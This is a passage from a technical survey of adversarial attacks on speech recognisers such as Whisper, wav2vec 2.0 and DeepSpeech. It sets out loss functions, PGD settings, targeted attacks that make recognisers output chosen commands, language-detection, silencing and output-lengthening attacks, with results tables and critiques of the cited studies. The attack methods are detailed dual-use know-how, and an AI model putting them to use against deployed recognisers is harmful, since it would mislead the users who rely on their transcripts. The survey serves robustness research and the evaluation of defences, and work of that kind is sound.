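A fixed alignment gives each frame its own target label, as in image classification, but it constrains the output more than the transcript does. If the three-frame example had to follow a-b, the loss would be 1.78 instead of 0.656, and the gradient sizes for the three frames would add up to 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8. The gradient would then be largest in the middle frame, which matters least to the text. The choice of alignment is therefore important. In their attack on Kaldi, Schönherr and colleagues used forced alignment to find the best starting point for backpropagation.

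The hybrid system's Viterbi decoder favours state sequences that are consistent over time, but the gradient of the acoustic network does not reflect this preference. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that averaging the gradient over several draws of a network's weights strengthens an attack. When Däubener and colleagues tried this on speech recognition networks that draw slightly different weights on each pass, the resulting adversarial examples were more likely to be transcribed as the original text. They suspect that the decoder is the cause.

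### One token at a time

An encoder-decoder recogniser multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Its loss is therefore a sum of ordinary cross-entropies:

$$L_{\mathrm{DEC}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x+\delta)$$

The model always receives the correct earlier tokens $y_{<i}$, even if it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. It lets the model score all the tokens in one pass without a search, which makes the loss differentiable.

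The loss scores each token given the correct preceding tokens, so it no longer matches what the decoder does after the first mistake. Suppose a transcript has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.1. One attack lowers all ten probabilities to 0.55. The loss rises to 5.98, but each correct token is still the most likely one, so greedy decoding produces the same text. Another attack lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.45, and gives a wrong token 0.5. The loss is only 0.89, but the transcript now starts with the wrong token, and every later token depends on that mistake, which the loss doesn't take into account. The first attack is still much better by the measure that gradient ascent maximizes.

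This problem affects targeted attacks less. If every token of the target sentence is the most likely one after the target tokens before it, greedy decoding will produce exactly that sentence, so teacher forcing tests the right condition. Even then, beam search can choose a different sentence with a better overall score. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper with its default beam of five candidates, so their results include the effect of beam search.

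In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) examined how much an early error affects the rest of a transcript. They used single-step attacks on the input features of a model that has both a CTC output and a decoder. They computed the gradient from a short window of tokens because they worried that summing the loss over the whole sentence would dilute a perturbation that could have thoroughly disrupted one step. When they attacked three tokens near the beginning of one synthetic sentence, the recogniser transcribed "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful" as "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". The damage stayed near the window, and the decoder recovered completely for the last four words. An early error can change everything after it, but this depends on how strongly the audio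 constrains the decoder.

Kürzinger and colleagues then moved the window along the sentence, scaled each window's gradient to the same total size, and added the results before taking the sign:

$$g = \sum_w \frac{\nabla_x L_w}{\|\nabla_x L_w\|_1}, \qquad \delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The scaling prevents one sensitive window from dominating the rest. On a tongue-twister, this attack produced a reported character error rate of 54.3%, against 41.3% for an attack on the CTC loss. The reported rates probably count subword tokens, since recounting the 54.3% transcript by letters gives about 30%. The test used only two synthetic sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence. All these attacks used the model's own transcript of the clean audio as the reference. Using the true transcript risks label leaking, where the perturbation is so predictable that the model can recover the right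 answer from it.

### Two losses at once

Many recognisers train one encoder with both losses and combine both scores when they decode. An attacker can also combine the losses, but the order of operations matters. Kürzinger and colleagues computed one sign perturbation from each loss and then mixed the two. At equal weights, the mixture scored 34.8% on the tongue-twister, lower than either perturbation alone. This may be because each perturbation changes every input value by +ε or −ε, so the two cancel wherever their signs differ, and the allowed change there goes unused.

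Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, combined the losses before taking the gradient, which avoids the cancellation:

$$L = \lambda L_{\mathrm{CTC}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\mathrm{DEC}}$$

The experiment ran targeted PGD for up to 2,000 steps, under an energy limit of 2.0, against models trained with different values of λ. The target texts were placeholder Latin of about the same length as the real transcripts. The table gives the word error rate against the target text after 2,000 steps, so a low number means the model's transcript nearly matched the target.

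| CTC weight in training | Decoding and attack use the same weight | Decoding and attack use the decoder alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (decoder only) | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 0.3 | 19.2% | 60.2% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 63.3% |
| 0.7 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| 1 (CTC only) | 7.1% | – |

The CTC output is the weak point. Training with it helps, as the last column shows, but only if the recogniser decodes without it. If the CTC output contributes to the transcript, even at a weight of 0.3, the attacker can use it to override the decoder. Das and Chau connect this with the "peaky" outputs of CTC networks, which tend to put nearly all of a frame's probability on one symbol, so an attacker could induce overconfident scores. They did not test this explanation. They also computed gradients for greedy decoding without an external language model, and a system with a full search could behave differently.

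An attacker should match the loss to the decoder. Olivier and Raj compared seven recognisers, including two encoder-decoder models trained with both losses. They attacked and decoded these two models through the decoder alone, and treated the encoders with their CTC outputs as separate recognisers.

### Aiming at the error rate itself

The attacker ultimately cares about word error rate, which neither loss measures directly. Word error rate counts whole edits, so it changes only when a word in the transcript changes, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cisse and colleagues noted that raising the CTC loss has no known guarantee of raising the error rate, and they designed Houdini as a substitute with a usable gradient.

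Let g(y) be the model's score for the correct transcript and g(ŷ) its score for a competing one, normally the transcript it predicts. For a CTC model, the same dynamic programming as before supplies both scores. Houdini multiplies the error rate by a probability:

$$L_H = \Pr_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(y) - g(\hat y) < \gamma\,\big]\cdot \mathrm{WER}(\hat y, y)$$

Here γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The probability is one half when the two transcripts score equally and approaches 1 as the wrong one pulls ahead. Houdini can therefore never exceed the real error rate, and it converges to it once the model is sure of its mistake. With Δ = g(y) − g(ŷ), the gradient is

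$$\nabla_x L_H = \frac{e^{-\Delta^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\mathrm{WER}(\hat y, y)\;\big(\nabla_x g(\hat y) - \nabla_x g(y)\big)$$

If the model transcribes a clip correctly, ŷ equals y and the expression is zero, so the attack can't start. Cisse and colleagues therefore let the attacker pick another ŷ, such as the model's second-best transcript. In their untargeted speech experiment, they set ŷ to "Forty Two" for every recording.

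That experiment limited the largest change to any input value, and the best step under such a limit follows the sign of the gradient. The error rate and the exponential only multiply the gradient by a positive factor, so taking the sign removes them. This leaves the sign of $\nabla_x g(\hat y) - \nabla_x g(y)$, which pushes the correct transcript's score down and a competitor's up. At the smallest budget, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack on the CTC loss (about 46% against 20%). Most of this gain probably comes from giving the attack a competitor to push towards, since a plain CTC attack only pushes away from the correct transcript, and much less comes from building the error rate into the loss.

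### Making the recogniser write a chosen sentence

For a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the maximisation under a fixed budget with a search for the smallest perturbation that works. With t as the chosen text, they solved

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta, t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech, and c sets how much the attack cares about the text compared with quietness. Each time the attack found a solution, they lowered τ and continued. They kept τ as a separate limit because minimising the peak directly tends to oscillate without settling. On average, the perturbations ended up 31 dB below the speech.

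The CTC loss makes this search somewhat wasteful. A loss of zero would guarantee the chosen text, but the decoder may output that text long before the loss reaches zero. In the three-frame example, it outputs "ab" at a loss of 0.656. The optimiser still keeps reducing the loss after that point. Similarly, if the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", minimising the CTC loss still uses some of the perturbation to make the A more like an A.

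Carlini and Wagner's remedy came from their earlier work on images. They took the alignment that the first solution had produced, fixed it, and replaced the loss in each frame with a margin:

$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{k\ne\pi_i} p_i(k) - p_i(\pi_i),\; 0\Big)$$

The paper prints the difference the other way round, which contradicts its own description. The margin drops to zero once the target symbol scores highest, so that frame no longer adds to the loss. Each frame also got its own weight $c_i$, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest. The average perturbation fell from −31 to −38 dB. However, these examples are guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding. Beam search often produced a transcript closer to the target than to the original, but not an exact match.

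Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence is much harder than making it output any wrong one. Under greedy decoding, an untargeted attack only has to stop one correct token from scoring highest, whereas a targeted attack has to make every chosen token score highest with the same perturbation. If each token of a twenty-token sentence succeeded 95% of the time, independently, the whole sentence would succeed only 36% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's measurements are consistent with this. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. A target of 50 characters per second, the most that DeepSpeech can output, required a perturbation only 18 dB quieter than the speech, while an empty transcript required one more than 45 dB quieter. Longer recordings were easier to use, partly because the attack can suppress unhelpful sounds and keep those that resemble the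 target.

A system can resist an attack that aims for a chosen sentence and still transcribe the speech badly. Däubener and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three kinds of network that estimate their own uncertainty. On those three, the attack produced only 40 to 70% of the false digits it aimed for, much less than on the ordinary network, but it damaged recognition of the original digits equally on all four. Nafez and colleagues observe that a guarantee that no small perturbation can change the transcript would also rule out targeted attacks, but neither they nor anyone they cite offers such a guarantee for a large recogniser.

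On Whisper, one token caused particular trouble. Olivier and Raj started from Carlini and Wagner's objective with cross-entropy in place of the CTC loss, and found that it struggled. When they looked into why, it was the first token that was especially hard to push towards the target. They gave it extra weight:

$$L = \frac{1}{N+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,L_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{N} L_i\Big]$$

$L_i$ is the cross-entropy of the i-th target token and N is the number of tokens. Olivier and Raj found that λ = 1 works well. This counts the first token twice, so in a ten-token sentence its share of the total weight rises from 10% to about 18%. With this loss, the attack made the models transcribe 53 to 100% of the clips as the chosen command, depending on the model. They report no success rates for the unweighted loss, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

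They don't explain why the first token is harder to change, but the decoder's structure suggests a reason. The decoder predicts later tokens partly from the text already in place, so after "OK", the word "Google" needs little support from the audio. The first token has only the control tokens before it, so the perturbation has to overcome the evidence of the real speech without that help. If this is right, most of the difficulty in a targeted attack on Whisper is in changing the start of the transcript, because the decoder's language model then helps produce the rest of the target.

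### What image attacks lose

PGD and its momentum versions need only a differentiable loss, so they accept any of the losses above. Other standard attacks rely on things that a classifier has and a recogniser lacks. The original Carlini-Wagner attack on images uses a margin between two class logits. A related loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides that margin by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits, so that merely rescaling the logits cannot hide the gradient:

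$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Both losses need a ranked list of answers, but a recogniser has no such list of whole transcripts. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and looks for the nearest point on it. But a recogniser has a boundary between every pair of possible transcripts, and the recogniser's search determines where these boundaries lie.

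This matters for testing defences because image researchers rely heavily on AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks meant to catch weaknesses that a single attack would miss. The four are PGD with an automatic step size, the same attack with the DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient. Nafez and colleagues rebuilt AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack for speech, with a limit of 27 dB.

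For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they replaced the margin with the sequence loss, either CTC or teacher-forced cross-entropy, and made the attack untargeted:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 - c\,L(x+\delta, y)$$

The rest follows the original closely. A change of variables through the tanh function keeps the samples within the legal range, the optimiser takes 1,000 steps, and a five-round binary search tunes c. Nafez and colleagues then projected the candidate with the highest error rate back into the allowed set. The original's margin loss can stop rewarding the attack once the answer is wrong, which leaves the optimiser free to shrink the perturbation, but the sequence loss keeps rewarding damage to a transcript that is already ruined. If the result exceeds the limit, the final projection may also undo some of the damage.

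Nafez and colleagues kept two of AutoAttack's four components, PGD and Square Attack. The PGD component maximizes the sequence loss with a momentum of 0.75. When progress stalls, it halves its step size and restarts from the best point so far. For Square Attack, they drew the squares on the time-frequency plane, converted them back into a waveform and projected the result to within the perturbation limit. Because this component needs no gradient, it can use the word error rate itself as its objective. For each recording, they counted the result of whichever component did more damage. Neither rebuilt attack was generally stronger than their own momentum-based PGD.

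The speech version of AutoAttack omits the DLR loss and FAB on the grounds that neither is well defined for sequences. That is true of whole transcripts, but a recogniser still ranks its symbols at each step, and Carlini and Wagner had already used a margin at that level by fixing the alignment. A DLR loss could likewise be computed for each token under teacher forcing, though it would have the same mismatch with real decoding as cross-entropy. Because the speech version lacks half of the ensemble, surviving it is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving AutoAttack on images.

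## Projected gradient descent on speech recognisers: results and kinds of error

### One run on one recording

Suppose an attacker has Whisper's weights, a ten-second recording and its correct transcript. The limit ε is 0.002 and the step size α is 0.0002. The perturbation δ starts as a list of 160,000 zeros.

The attack program adds δ to the recording and computes the teacher-forced loss for the correct transcript. One backward pass gives the gradient for every sample. The program raises samples with a positive gradient and lowers those with a negative gradient, each by 0.0002. It then projects δ and repeats these steps.

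A sample with an original value of 0.0500 reaches 0.0520 after ten steps if its gradient stays positive. The eleventh step would take it to 0.0522, but the projection puts it back at 0.0520. If the sign then flips, the twelfth step moves it to 0.0518. After a few dozen steps, many samples are at the top or bottom of their range.

None of this produces any text, so the attacker has to run the decoder's search separately to see the new transcript. A targeted attack can do this periodically and stop when the chosen sentence appears. An untargeted attack has no natural stopping point because a transcript can nearly always get worse, so researchers usually fix the number of steps in advance.

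How far a sample can move depends on both the number of steps and the step size α. A sample needs ε/α steps in the same direction to get from zero to the edge of its range, and twice as many to cross the whole range. In their study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj took 200 steps of 0.1ε, enough to cross the range ten times. This took about two minutes per recording for the medium-sized model on one A100 graphics processor. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 steps of 0.04ε, enough to cross the range exactly once. With those settings, a sample that moves the wrong way for the first fifteen steps can reach at most 0.8ε in the right direction.

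Large steps have the opposite problem, because a fixed sign step keeps jumping over the best value for a sample if that value lies inside the sample's range. Nafez and colleagues therefore halve the step size whenever the loss has gone ten steps in a row without improving, so the attack can make large changes early and finer ones later. If the count restarts after each halving, a run of 50 steps can use at most four halvings, which reduce the step to a sixteenth of its original size.

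The loss doesn't have to involve a transcript. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) attacks language models that accept audio and are prompted to transcribe it. The attack increases the distance between the audio encoder's outputs on the perturbed and clean recordings, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the much larger language model. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses a similar distance as a baseline alongside PGD on the CTC loss. The distance takes less compute and needs no transcript, but a large change in the encoder's output may still leave the words intact.

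### Which architectures resist

By 2022, most published attacks had been tried on one or two recognisers, often DeepSpeech. Olivier and Raj compared seven recognisers on the clean test set of LibriSpeech. Two were encoder-decoders, one built from Transformers and the other from long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process the frames in order and keep a running summary. Two more consisted of the encoders from these models, decoded with CTC. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0.

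Under 100 steps of untargeted PGD, the encoder-decoders made fewer errors than the CTC models. The Transformers also held up better than the LSTMs. But when Olivier and Raj used the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, the Transformers became the easier victims:

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Carlini-Wagner success | SNR of that attack | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
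| LSTM with CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer with CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (three versions) | 2.9–6.3% | 100% | 32–35 dB | 11.1–16.6% |

Olivier and Raj suspect that the encoder-decoders owe their advantage to gradient obfuscation, where harmful perturbations exist within the limit but the gradient is a poor guide to them. Stacking a decoder on an encoder makes the network deeper, and depth is a known cause of gradient obfuscation. As evidence, they cite the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works better when optimisation is difficult and succeeded every time on the Transformer encoder-decoder with a quiet perturbation.

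The last column supports their argument, although they do not use it that way. The genetic attack does not use gradients, so obfuscating them cannot weaken it. It raised the WER of the two encoder-decoders by 20.5 and 17.5 points, and that of their CTC counterparts by 18.1 and 14.8. The encoder-decoders therefore had no advantage against this attack and, if anything, did slightly worse. This evidence is thin, since the genetic attack is weak even at 20 dB and they ran it on only 100 recordings.

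Olivier and Raj say that obfuscation doesn't explain why LSTMs and Transformers changed places between the two attacks. The change is hard to explain partly because untargeted PGD and the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack differ in goal as well as algorithm. In an LSTM, a disturbance at one moment feeds into every later state, which might help an attacker who wants any errors but hinder one who needs an exact sentence. Running PGD with a target and Carlini-Wagner without one, on the same models, would separate the effect of the goal from that of the algorithm. Until someone does this, a low WER under PGD is weak evidence that an architecture is robust.

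### Whisper in 2022

OpenAI released Whisper later that year, after training it on 680,000 hours of audio. It was unusually robust to background noise, and Olivier and Raj tested whether it was also robust to adversarial perturbations. They ran untargeted PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings and the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on 17. For comparison, they included a Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was trained only on LibriSpeech. Names ending in ".en" are English-only versions of Whisper.

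| Model | Clean WER | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB | Targeted success (average SNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 100% (37 dB) |
| tiny.en | 3.4% | 89.6% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 94.1% (41.3 dB) |
| base.en | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 81.7% | 100% (38.7 dB) |
| small.en | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 82.4% (40.0 dB) |
| medium.en | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 39.3% | 76.5% (40.5 dB) |
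| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% | 82.3% (36.6 dB) |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 76.5% (35.1 dB) |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 52.9% (32.0 dB) |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% (29.5 dB) |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 82.4% (26.6 dB) |

White noise at 0 dB is as strong as the speech. A perturbation at 40 dB has a ten-thousandth of that energy, but on the large model the two did almost the same damage (32.6% and 34.1%). The SpeechBrain model and Whisper small are roughly similar in size, and PGD degraded them about equally. Under white noise, however, SpeechBrain's WER was 89.1% and Whisper's only 52.0%. So Whisper's training data made it much more resistant to random noise but gave no visible benefit against PGD.

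Model size helped more: the WER under attack at 35 dB fell from 103% for the tiny model to 45.3% for the large one, although the clean WER of the small, medium and large models differs by only half a point. Some of this improvement may again be obfuscation, since the larger models are also deeper. Olivier and Raj did not run a gradient-free attack on Whisper, which could have tested this.

The targeted results are less orderly, partly because there are only 17 recordings. Each recording changes the success rate by almost six percentage points, and the gap between small (52.9%) and large (82.4%) is only five recordings. The larger multilingual models did need louder perturbations. The average SNRs for medium and large are below 30 dB, which contradicts the paper's statement that an attack counted as successful only if its SNR was above 30 dB. Those two success rates probably include perturbations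 that the rule should have excluded.

### Newer recognisers

These figures are four years old, and the models have changed. In 2026, Nafez and colleagues attacked four larger recognisers, including Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a faster version of the large model, and MMS-1B, a CTC model with a billion parameters that supports over a thousand languages. The speech came from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The attack used 50 steps of PGD with momentum and the step halving described above, at 27 dB. The table gives the WER before and after the attack.

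| Recogniser | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 15.3% → 118.1% | 22.2% → 147.9% | 38.4% → 164.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 13.4% → 128.0% | 16.9% → 158.6% | 37.2% → 158.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (multilingual, CTC) | 18.8% → 102.0% | 30.0% → 117.2% | 35.0% → 124.9% |
| MMS-1B (CTC) | 12.9% → 104.7% | 19.8% → 171.0% | 34.1% → 136.4% |

The attack made every one of these recognisers useless. The results give no sign that several years of progress on clean speech have made recognisers any more robust. They also don't show that newer models are weaker, because this attack adds momentum, the languages are different, and the perturbation limit is 8 dB louder than the looser limit in the Whisper study.

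The encoder-decoders no longer do better than the CTC models either. By character error rate, which depends less on how the output splits into words, both Whisper models did worse than both CTC models in each of the three languages (79 to 89% against 55 to 85%). The 2022 ranking may apply only to the models and attack tested then.

An attack's results depend heavily on its settings. Liao and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on Whisper-small with 999 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set, limiting the change to each audio sample to 0.02. The WER rose from 4.75% to 61.06%. Olivier and Raj had already reached 89.8% on a model of the same size and the same test set, with a limit of 0.005, a quarter as large. For speech with an RMS level of 0.1, a perturbation that reaches the 0.02 limit at every sample has an SNR of only 14 dB.

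The larger limit contains every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so the lower figure can hardly reflect the model's true weakness. The shorter run is one likely cause. Different decoding or text normalisation may be another, since the two studies also report different clean WERs (4.75% and 2.0%). Liao and colleagues tuned their PGD by choosing the settings with the highest WER among those that kept predicted speech quality above a threshold. Even so, citing 61% as PGD's strength on Whisper-small would understate it considerably. A white-box result is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, and how close it comes to the maximum depends on the optimiser.

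### Attacking a class label inside the recogniser

Multilingual Whisper models detect the language of a recording before transcribing it, unless the user has specified one. The model picks one language from a fixed list, and this choice becomes one of the control tokens at the start of the decoder's prompt. Language detection is in effect classification, so an attacker can use the same loss as in attacks on image classifiers, cross-entropy on a single label.

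Olivier and Raj used targeted PGD to make Whisper-medium detect English, Tagalog or Serbian instead of the true language. They tested 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages. Thirty steps at 45 dB were enough, whereas the attack on the transcript used 200 steps at 35 or 40 dB. A perturbation at 45 dB has about one thirty-thousandth of the energy of the speech.

The attack doesn't optimise the loss on the transcript, but it still degrades the transcript because the decoder conditions every later token on the wrong language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, the WER went above 100%. Whisper is also weaker on clean speech in such languages, so the attack didn't cause all of those errors. The WER reached 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian with some choices of false language. It rose less for Italian and English, by 16 to 60 points, and didn't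 change for English when English was the target. For the most affected languages, the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true language and the false one.

They also trained a single 30-second perturbation to make the recogniser identify any recording as Serbian, using 70 sentences that were not in the test. At almost 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language. A perturbation that works on new recordings is much harder to find for whole transcripts, which differ from one recording to the next. When the target is a language, every recording can share the same wrong label, as in an image attack.

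This weakness is easier to avoid than the others. A user who knows the language being spoken can specify it, so that the model doesn't use its language detector. The English-only models have no such detector to attack.

### Errors that only a transcript can have

A speech recogniser can fail in several ways, whereas an image classifier that fails gives one wrong label. Nafez and colleagues found that the kind of error depends on the recogniser's architecture.

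Whisper's decoder predicts each token partly from the tokens it has already produced. Once the perturbation has corrupted the encoder's output, an early wrong token can start a loop in which the decoder keeps repeating a phrase, each repetition making the next more likely. Alternatively, the decoder stops relying on the audio and generates text from what it has learned about language. In one Portuguese example, the speaker says that the train arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper writes the equivalent of "Subtitles by the Amara.org community. Thank you for watching", presumably because its training data included subtitles. The text is fluent, so a reader who hasn't heard the recording has no reason to distrust it.

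CTC models have no such feedback, so an error in one place need not affect the text elsewhere. Besides substituting and deleting words, they break them up. A Polish phrase of three words came out as five fragments, with "zbiory" (harvests) turned into "z biory". None of the five matched a word in the phrase, which makes three substitutions and two insertions, a WER of 167%. The character error rate is only around 30%, so a Polish speaker could probably guess the original.

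Nafez and colleagues describe Whisper's errors as mainly insertions and those of CTC models as mainly substitutions and deletions, but only the loops among their examples clearly fit this description. Whisper replaces the ten-word Portuguese sentence with seven words, none of them from the original. This counts as seven substitutions and three deletions, so the WER is exactly 100% with no insertions. The Polish phrase from a CTC model, however, does have insertions.

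The average error rates don't settle the question either. Whisper-medium's WER of 164.2% on Arabic means at least 64 inserted words for every 100 spoken. If those words were of normal length, they alone would account for at least 64 points of the 85.2% character error rate, leaving at most 21, which is too few for text unrelated to the speech. Many of the inserted words must therefore have been short, or the output must have kept more of the original than the examples suggest. Separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions would answer the question, but the paper doesn't give them. Its account of the mechanism is still convincing, because only a decoder that takes its own output as input can get stuck in this way.

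A CTC model that outputs characters can produce at most one per frame. Because wav2vec 2.0 has 49 frames per second, several times the number of letters a speaker produces in that time, this limit still allows a great many spurious one-letter words.

### What the error rate hides

Capping WER at 100% hides differences between results, although rates above 100% can look like mistakes. If the averages in the table of newer recognisers were capped, all twelve attacked results would become 100%, including those for the multilingual wav2vec 2.0 on Polish (102.0%) and MMS-1B on Portuguese (171.0%). Capping each recording's WER before averaging can lower even an average that isn't above 100%. If two equally long recordings have WERs of 0% and 200%, their average is 100% without a cap and 50% with one.

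Leaving WER uncapped also has a drawback, because a single loop can dominate the average in a small test. If a recogniser writes 200 wrong words for a 20-word recording, the WER for that recording is 1,000%, which adds over 13 points to the average of a test with 75 recordings of equal length. The median, or the share of recordings above 100%, would show whether the attack had affected most recordings or only a few.

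Measuring an attack's effect also requires subtracting the clean word error rate (WER) from the attacked WER. Whisper-medium's attacked WER was 16 points higher on Arabic than on Portuguese, but so was its clean WER. The attack added 125.8 points in one language and 125.7 in the other. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a benchmark for recognisers under noise and attack, uses the increase in WER for its adversarial tests for this or a similar reason.

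In a targeted attack, a WER above 100% can mean that the attack failed rather than did great damage. Schönherr and colleagues explain that a recogniser may transcribe the original speech as well as the attacker's sentence, and the extra words then count as insertions.

WER cannot distinguish a garbled transcript from a fluent false one, however it is adjusted. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) uses "hallucination" for fluent output that is unrelated in meaning to the speech. In that study, recognisers deliberately trained on mismatched recordings and transcripts had similar WERs, except for one that often copied repeated sequences from its training data. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* reports both WER and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity would pick out gibberish, but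 a fluent false sentence about subtitles could still score well. Detecting that kind of failure requires comparing the meaning of the output with what the speaker said.

### Silence and endless output

An encoder-decoder recogniser stops when it produces a special end-of-text token, which an attack can target like any other label. If the attack makes this token come first, the transcript is empty, and if it prevents the token from appearing, the decoder keeps producing text.

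In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to make Whisper return an empty transcript. They optimised a 0.64-second burst of sound to make the end token the most probable first token, and placed it before the speech. As in PGD, they clipped the burst's samples to a fixed limit after every gradient step. The same burst worked on nearly any recording. Across eight Whisper models, it caused empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of LibriSpeech test recordings, while random noise of the same kind caused none.

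This attack resembles the one on the language detector more than ordinary PGD on a transcript, because the attacker has only one decision to change, at the very start, and wants the same output for every recording. The recordings that still produced text were mostly long. On the medium model, they averaged 43 words without the attack and lost almost half of their text under it. The recordings that produced no text under the attack averaged 17 words without it.

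Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, examined how little sound such an attack needs. On the two English-only models they tested, tiny.en and small.en, the burst still worked at a quarter of the original amplitude, and at that level it could be about 0.4 seconds long. They then relaxed the goal from producing the end token first to raising its average probability over the first few positions, so the recogniser might write a few words before stopping. They hoped this partial suppression would allow an even quieter burst.

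The evidence that partial suppression, the looser goal, works better than the original attack is mixed. In Wong and Shen's main comparison, partial suppression silenced 99.5% of recordings on small.en but left an average output length of 123, about the same as with no attack. These figures can't both be right. In a second set of results, which makes more sense, partial suppression silenced 97.9% of recordings on tiny.en, compared with 80.4% for the original attack, but only 22.5% on small.en, compared with 94.8%. Wong and Shen say that training on small.en did not converge and that most results come from a single run. Partial suppression may well be better, but so far only the results on tiny.en, the smallest Whisper model, support this.

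Lengthening attacks lower the end token's probability, usually to waste time and computing power. Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, reduced the token's average probability over the whole output and, in the last position, also tried to make the second most likely token replace it. On LibriSpeech, the average output of Speech2Text grew from 22 tokens to 1,001, and the time per recording from about 0.2 to 8.7 seconds. The output might have been longer if 1,001 tokens had not been the maximum allowed. Whisper was much more resistant, going from 23 tokens to 43. Gaussian noise of similar size left the length of both models' output almost unchanged.

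CTC models are not exposed to this attack in the same way, because they have no end token and the length of the recording fixes the number of frames they process, whatever text they output.

WER is a poor measure of attacks that silence a model or lengthen its running time. In the tests by Liao and colleagues on undefended Whisper-small, the silencing attack had the highest WER of all the attacks they compared, at 99.52%, and SlothSpeech had the lowest, at 39.50%. But an empty transcript can't have a WER much above 100%, and an attack on running time may succeed with most of the words still correct. For example, the attack in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), on models that answer speech with speech, left the content of the answers largely unchanged but extended them with sound that carried little information. The outputs averaged 950 tokens. Without the loss term that suppresses the end token,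 they averaged 289, and the success rate fell from 84% to 12%.

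## When a perturbation made on one recogniser fools another

An attacker who lacks a recogniser's weights can compute a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. This often works on image classifiers. For speech, researchers disagreed for several years about whether it works at all, partly because they used different measures of success, and the same perturbation can fail completely by one measure and succeed by another. Some counted only recordings that the target model transcribed exactly as the attacker's chosen sentence. Others counted the share of the chosen words that appeared in the model's output, or the errors against the true transcript.

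### A quarter of a million failures

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same LibriSpeech data with the same settings, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran targeted PGD on them for 1,000 steps to make a source copy transcribe them as chosen sentences such as "open the door" and "turn off all the cameras". They kept only the files that the source transcribed as the chosen sentence with a confidence above 0.9, then tested them on the eight copies with other seeds and on one more copy with the same seed as the source. None of the roughly 250,000 files produced the chosen sentence on another copy.

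The text gives 250,000 files for eight sentences, while the table lists nine sentences and a total of 239,968, which leaves out the 64,293 files for "open the door". This discrepancy hardly matters when the result is zero. It matters more that the files are not independent. The 98 recordings, eight sentences and nine source models make 7,056 combinations, which is still a large number of failed attacks. Each combination has about 34 files, presumably from different steps of the same run.

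A tight limit on the perturbation cannot explain the failures either. The attack could change each sample by up to 5%. If that means 5% of full scale, the SNR could be as low as 6 dB for speech with an RMS level of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner's attack also failed in a parallel test. None of 17,243 files transferred, and the chosen sentence was not even among the target model's ten most likely transcripts.

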